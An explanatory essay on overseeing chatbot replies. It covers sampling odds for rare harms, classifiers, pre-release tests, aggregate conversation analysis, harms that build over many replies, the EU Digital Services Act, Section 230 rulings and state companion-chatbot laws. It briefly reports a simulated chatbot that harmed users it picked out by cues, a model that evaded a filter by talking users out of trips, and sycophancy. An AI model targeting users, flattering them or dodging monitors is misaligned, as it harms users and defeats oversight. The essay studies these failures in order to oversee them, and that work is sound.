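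A chatbot can affect its whole audience without its provider intending it, for example by making essays more alike or moving opinions in one direction. This is a better argument for measuring and disclosing such effects than for steering users towards a goal they haven't chosen.

The objection is also stronger against some goals than others. If the driver asks whether the bus lane is a good idea, including the main findings and the passengers' best argument makes the answer more complete, and it also adds to the facts people share. But if the driver asks for the strongest speech against the lane, a provider that secretly weakened the speech to promote social harmony would fail the user. Providers could state in published model specifications which social goals a chatbot pursues, so that people at least know about them before they ask.

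## Oversight when no two people see the same thing

Publishing a goal for a chatbot does not ensure that the chatbot follows it, so someone has to check what it writes. Social media companies developed their checks for posts that many people see, and these work much less well on replies that only one person sees.

### How platforms oversee a pool

Suppose someone uploads a doctored video of a councillor taking a bribe to approve the Mill Road bus lane. Users can report it, which puts it in a moderator's queue. Software can compare it with files that moderators have already removed. The platform can also send any video to a reviewer once it passes a set number of views, even if nobody has reported it.

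The comparison uses a hash, a short code computed from the file. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which give similar files similar codes. If each code has 64 bits and the software accepts up to six differing bits, a slightly cropped copy may still match. Two random codes would match only about once in 220 billion comparisons. The method is much less useful for text, because a chatbot can word the same false claim in thousands of ways.

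Once a moderator removes a video, nobody else can watch it, and the platform can use its hash to block most new copies. If a video with 50,000 views would have reached a million, one decision prevents 950,000 views. Wrongly removing an accurate video also hides it from everyone. Removal doesn't help people who have already watched the video, and moderators may never see a harmful post in a small private group.

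Reviewing popular items first is efficient because a few items get most of the attention. If a million new videos get 100 million views in a day, the top 10,000 might account for 80 million of them. A platform could then check 80% of what people watched by reviewing 1% of the videos. If a chatbot writes 100 million replies, each for a different person, reviewing 1% of them checks only 1% of what people read.

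### What a random sample can miss

One decision about a post can determine whether a million people see it. The chatbot's reply to Nina reaches only her, and she has already read it by the time anyone reviews it, so the review is useful mainly as evidence of how the chatbot will reply to other people.

Rare harms are hard to find this way. If a harm occurs in a share p of replies, a random sample of n replies contains at least one case with probability

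1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a harm occurs once in 100,000 replies, a sample of 10,000 has about a 9.5% chance of containing even one case. At that rate, a chatbot that writes 100 million replies a day would produce about 1,000 cases.

| Replies sampled | Harm in 1 of 1,000 replies | Harm in 1 of 100,000 | Harm in 1 of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 3% |
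| 1.5 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 14% |

Reading 300,000 replies at a minute each would take 5,000 hours. A sample with no harmful replies is also weak evidence of safety. If reviewers find no harm in 10,000 replies, they can be 95% confident only that the rate of harmful replies is below about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million replies a day, that could still mean 30,000 harmful ones daily.

Reviewers are more likely to find a case if they sample replies to the users they expect to be harmed. If all the cases involve 2% of users, who receive 2% of the replies, the rate among those users is 1 in 2,000. A sample of 10,000 of their replies then has a 99.3% chance of containing a case. But reviewers have to know which users to sample. The simulated chatbot that learned to harm 2% of its users identified them from cues in their conversations that a reviewer might not recognize.

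### Checking every reply with a classifier

A provider can avoid sampling by running a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and acceptable, on every reply before the user sees it. But even a very accurate classifier raises many false alarms when harm is rare.

A classifier that catches 95% of harmful replies and wrongly flags one acceptable reply in a thousand would stop 950 of the 1,000 harmful replies among the 100 million daily replies, along with about 100,000 acceptable ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A slower model could recheck the flagged replies. If it also caught 95% of the harmful ones, wrongly flagged 1% of the acceptable ones, and made mistakes unrelated to the first model's, the two together would stop about 900 harmful replies and 1,000 acceptable ones.

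Replies whose harm depends on the reader are hard to classify. "Try eating a little less this week" may be sensible advice for one person and dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, so the classifier needs more than the reply as input. A chatbot can also learn to avoid a filter without becoming safer, as the model in the booking experiment did when it started talking users out of their trips.

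### Written rules and tests before release

A chatbot's developer writes down how the model should behave, trains it accordingly, and can test how it responds to a thousand difficult situations before release. A platform can publish rules for its creators, but it can't test them this way before letting them post.

Tests can find rare harms much faster than random sampling because developers can choose prompts likely to cause them. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 ordinary replies but once in 100 replies to these prompts, 300 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the results don't show how often the harm occurs in ordinary use, and developers can only write prompts for problems they have thought of.

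Written rules also have little effect unless someone tests whether models follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when GPT-4o's sycophantic update passed its release review. According to OpenAI, the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, though it also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. The company was still extending its tests for hallucination and deception, and used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

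### Studying conversations in aggregate

Developers can also look for problems in real conversations without having employees read them. In their study of disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool that analyzes conversations while protecting users' privacy. An AI model describes the behavior in each conversation, and Clio groups similar descriptions and summarizes each group.

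With 1.5 million conversations, the study was almost certain to include a harm that occurs in 1 in 100,000, though the AI raters still had to recognize it. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The groups also showed patterns that a release test could easily have missed. Some users called Claude "Master" or a similar title and asked its permission for basic decisions, in conversations that ran from six exchanges to more than a hundred.

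Aggregate data can show that something is changing without showing why. In conversations that users had submitted with feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. The increase could reflect Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, a change in who submitted feedback, or greater trust in AI among users, but the data can't separate these explanations.

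Protecting privacy can also hide harm to small groups. If a tool reported only patterns that appeared in at least 1,000 conversations, it would leave out a harm that occurred 15 times in 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues argue that small distortions in a person's beliefs or choices can compound over time, but privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts.

### Harm that builds up over many replies

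Some harms are visible only across many replies. Nina might ask every few days whether she should see a physiotherapist about her sore knee, and the chatbot might always suggest waiting a little longer. Each answer could be reasonable for a knee that has been sore for a few days, but after three months the answers together would have kept her from getting treatment.

A classifier that scores each reply separately would miss this. If it flagged replies with a risk score above 0.8, thirty replies that each scored 0.3 would all pass. To detect the pattern, the provider would need to link Nina's conversations and track how long her knee had been sore. That means keeping a detailed record of her health, which creates a privacy risk.

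Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit alleging a similar harm. The pastor says that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. This is only his side of the case, but it illustrates why user reports matter. The person affected may know what happened across many conversations and afterwards, which the provider can't see in any one transcript.

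Incident reports miss people who don't realize a chatbot has harmed them, and they rarely show how common a problem is. They are also much less likely to reveal a harmful reply written for one person than a harmful public post. If 1% of readers report harmful content, a post with 10,000 readers will get about 100 reports, but a reply with one reader has a 99% chance of getting none.

### Changing the author everywhere at once

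A provider can change the behavior of the model that generates the content, which is a large advantage for oversight. When YouTube stopped ranking by clicks, it had to wait for millions of uploaders to notice and adapt, and some found new tricks. After GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone in about a day, which no platform could do with human creators.

Reviewing a single reply therefore has a much wider effect. If one report about Nina's knee leads the developer to correct how the model handles persistent injuries, the correction can protect everyone who later asks about such an injury. But the developer has to fix the general fault, because a rule that mentions only knees would leave the same bad advice in place for shoulders.

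Central control also spreads mistakes quickly. OpenAI's faulty update reached users in two days. A hurried correction can introduce new faults, so it needs testing too. A developer that publishes its model's weights mostly gives up this control, because it can't update the copies on other people's computers.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act covers

European law also treats ranking and generating differently. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties, which Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, lists. They must:

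- offer at least one recommendation option that does not use profiling
- assess and reduce the systemic risks they create
- undergo an independent audit every year
- give vetted researchers access to internal data
- publish a repository of the advertisements they run

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which makes it subject to stricter rules. The Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, so as of December 2026 the company does not yet have to meet those rules.

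The designation clearly covers ChatGPT's web search, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is less clear whether the designation also covers replies that ChatGPT writes without searching. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to prompts, including by searching the web.

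Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The Commission took the same approach with Snapchat, which it designated for its social network, not its messaging. They argue that the chat function could still fall within the risk assessment, because the DSA also requires companies to assess a service's "related systems".

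Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) go further in *Between search and platform*, arguing that a model without web access does the same job as a search engine because it answers questions using patterns learned from much of the internet. Under the DSA's definition, a search engine must let people search, in principle, the whole web, but it may present the results in any format. Counting the model as a search engine would keep a company from escaping the law by turning off web search. But a model that answers from its parameters doesn't search any websites, so the argument fits the purpose of the definition better than its wording. Treating such replies as part of a related system seems the easier way to bring them under the DSA.

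Other chatbots may get different treatment. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were built into a social network, as Grok is.

Even where the duties apply, some are hard to transfer to chatbots. The duty to explain a recommender's parameters falls on online platforms, but the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. A search engine of this size must still offer an option without profiling, and Olaizola Rosenblat suggests OpenAI could do this by letting users turn off memory and open a temporary chat. But a person may mention their job, health and politics within one conversation, and the chatbot will use all of it in its next answer, because it could hardly hold a conversation otherwise.

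Risk assessment and audits transfer more easily because they concern the whole service. Data access is likely to help vetted researchers most. The DSA also gives other researchers a right to publicly accessible data, but ChatGPT's conversations are private, unlike many posts on social networks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, draw readers away from news sites.

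The advertising repository could make one part of private conversations visible. In August 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in Europe, matched to the subject of the conversation. Advertisers can supply "context hints" about where their products may be relevant. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that OpenAI should publish these hints because they would show whether a company had asked to appear beside conversations about symptoms or relationship problems. OpenAI might object that the law covers ads aimed at groups of people, not ads aimed at topics.

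### Section 230 and who wrote the words

In the United States, a company's protection from liability for online content depends largely on who created the content. Section 230 of the Communications Act, added in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It doesn't protect a service from liability for information that it helped create.

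Appeals courts have disagreed about whether recommending a post counts as the platform's own speech. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook when its algorithms recommended other people's content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit allowed claims over a video of a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to a ten-year-old girl, who died after attempting it. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression. The Supreme Court heard a similar dispute in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but resolved it without interpreting Section 230.

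In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit also weakened the protection by ruling that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticizes the decision because the law's main benefit had been early dismissal of weak cases. A platform can still win under Section 230, but it may have to spend more time and money in court first.

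After Meta lost a case in Los Angeles over a young woman's mental health, it asked the judge to overturn the verdict on the ground that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. A chatbot's developer would find that argument much harder to make, because its own system wrote the replies. The argument would be stronger if the chatbot had quoted a website word for word than if it had combined several sources into a new claim.

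Two early American rulings on chatbot output did not settle how Section 230 applies. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false statement by ChatGPT, partly because its recipient had not believed it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's claims over her son's death to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

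Techdirt's *Liability* page describes a temporary injunction from the Regional Court of Munich against Google, whose AI Overviews had falsely connected two publishers to scams. The claims did not appear in any of the sources Google linked to. The court held that the overview was Google's own content, unlike a list of search results, and that Google was directly responsible for it. The order doesn't bind American courts, but its reasoning closely follows the difference between selecting a statement and writing one.

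Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that American courts should hold developers accountable for the harm their systems cause. Liability would give developers a reason to look for rare harms that users seldom report, though it could also make chatbots refuse useful requests. Eight states took a different route in October 2026, when they sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults.

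### Laws on companion chatbots

New state laws regulate how chatbots behave towards children rather than depending on who published a particular statement. California's is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The table draws on the text of Adam's Law published by CalMatters (2026) and on the New York State Senate bill *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). Both laws protect users under 18.

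| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 10, 2026 | October 28, 2026 |
| Main rules take effect | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Flattery | Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent excessive praise | Banned, along with sycophancy |
| Memory | Off by default | No health or personal information from earlier sessions or more than 12 hours ago |
| Time limits | One hour per session and two hours per day by default | None |
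| Oversight | Risk assessment before release, public incident reporting and independent audits | Lawsuits by the attorney general, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation |

Neither set of rules was in force in December 2026, but both states already had narrower laws. According to the New York State Senate's summary, New York's 2025 law covers users of all ages and requires companion chatbots to direct people who express thoughts of self-harm to crisis services. The chatbots must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at least once a day and during conversations longer than three hours.

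California's approach suits a system whose outputs nobody can list in advance. Operators must assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and show auditors what they did to reduce those risks. An operator can comply even if its chatbot occasionally gives a flattering reply, provided its precautions were reasonable. The first audits of existing products are not due until 2029, so it will take years to learn how well this works.

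New York's law is stricter but harder to apply. It covers features that generate flattery at any point in an interaction, and no developer can guarantee that a language model will never flatter anyone. It also leaves several terms undefined. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum questions where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. If a chatbot praises a student's essay, for example, a court may have to decide whether the essay deserved it.

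California also addresses the problem that only the user sees a private reply. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. However, when the threat is credible and imminent, the statute lets an operator either notify a parent through a linked account or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline.

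The limits on memory and time are the most direct response to harm that builds up over many replies. They make it harder for a chatbot to use what a child has confided over months to deepen the child's dependence. But memory can also help a chatbot detect that a child has seemed worse every day for a week. California's law allows operators to use earlier information when necessary for the child's safety, but New York's restriction on old health information has no such exception.
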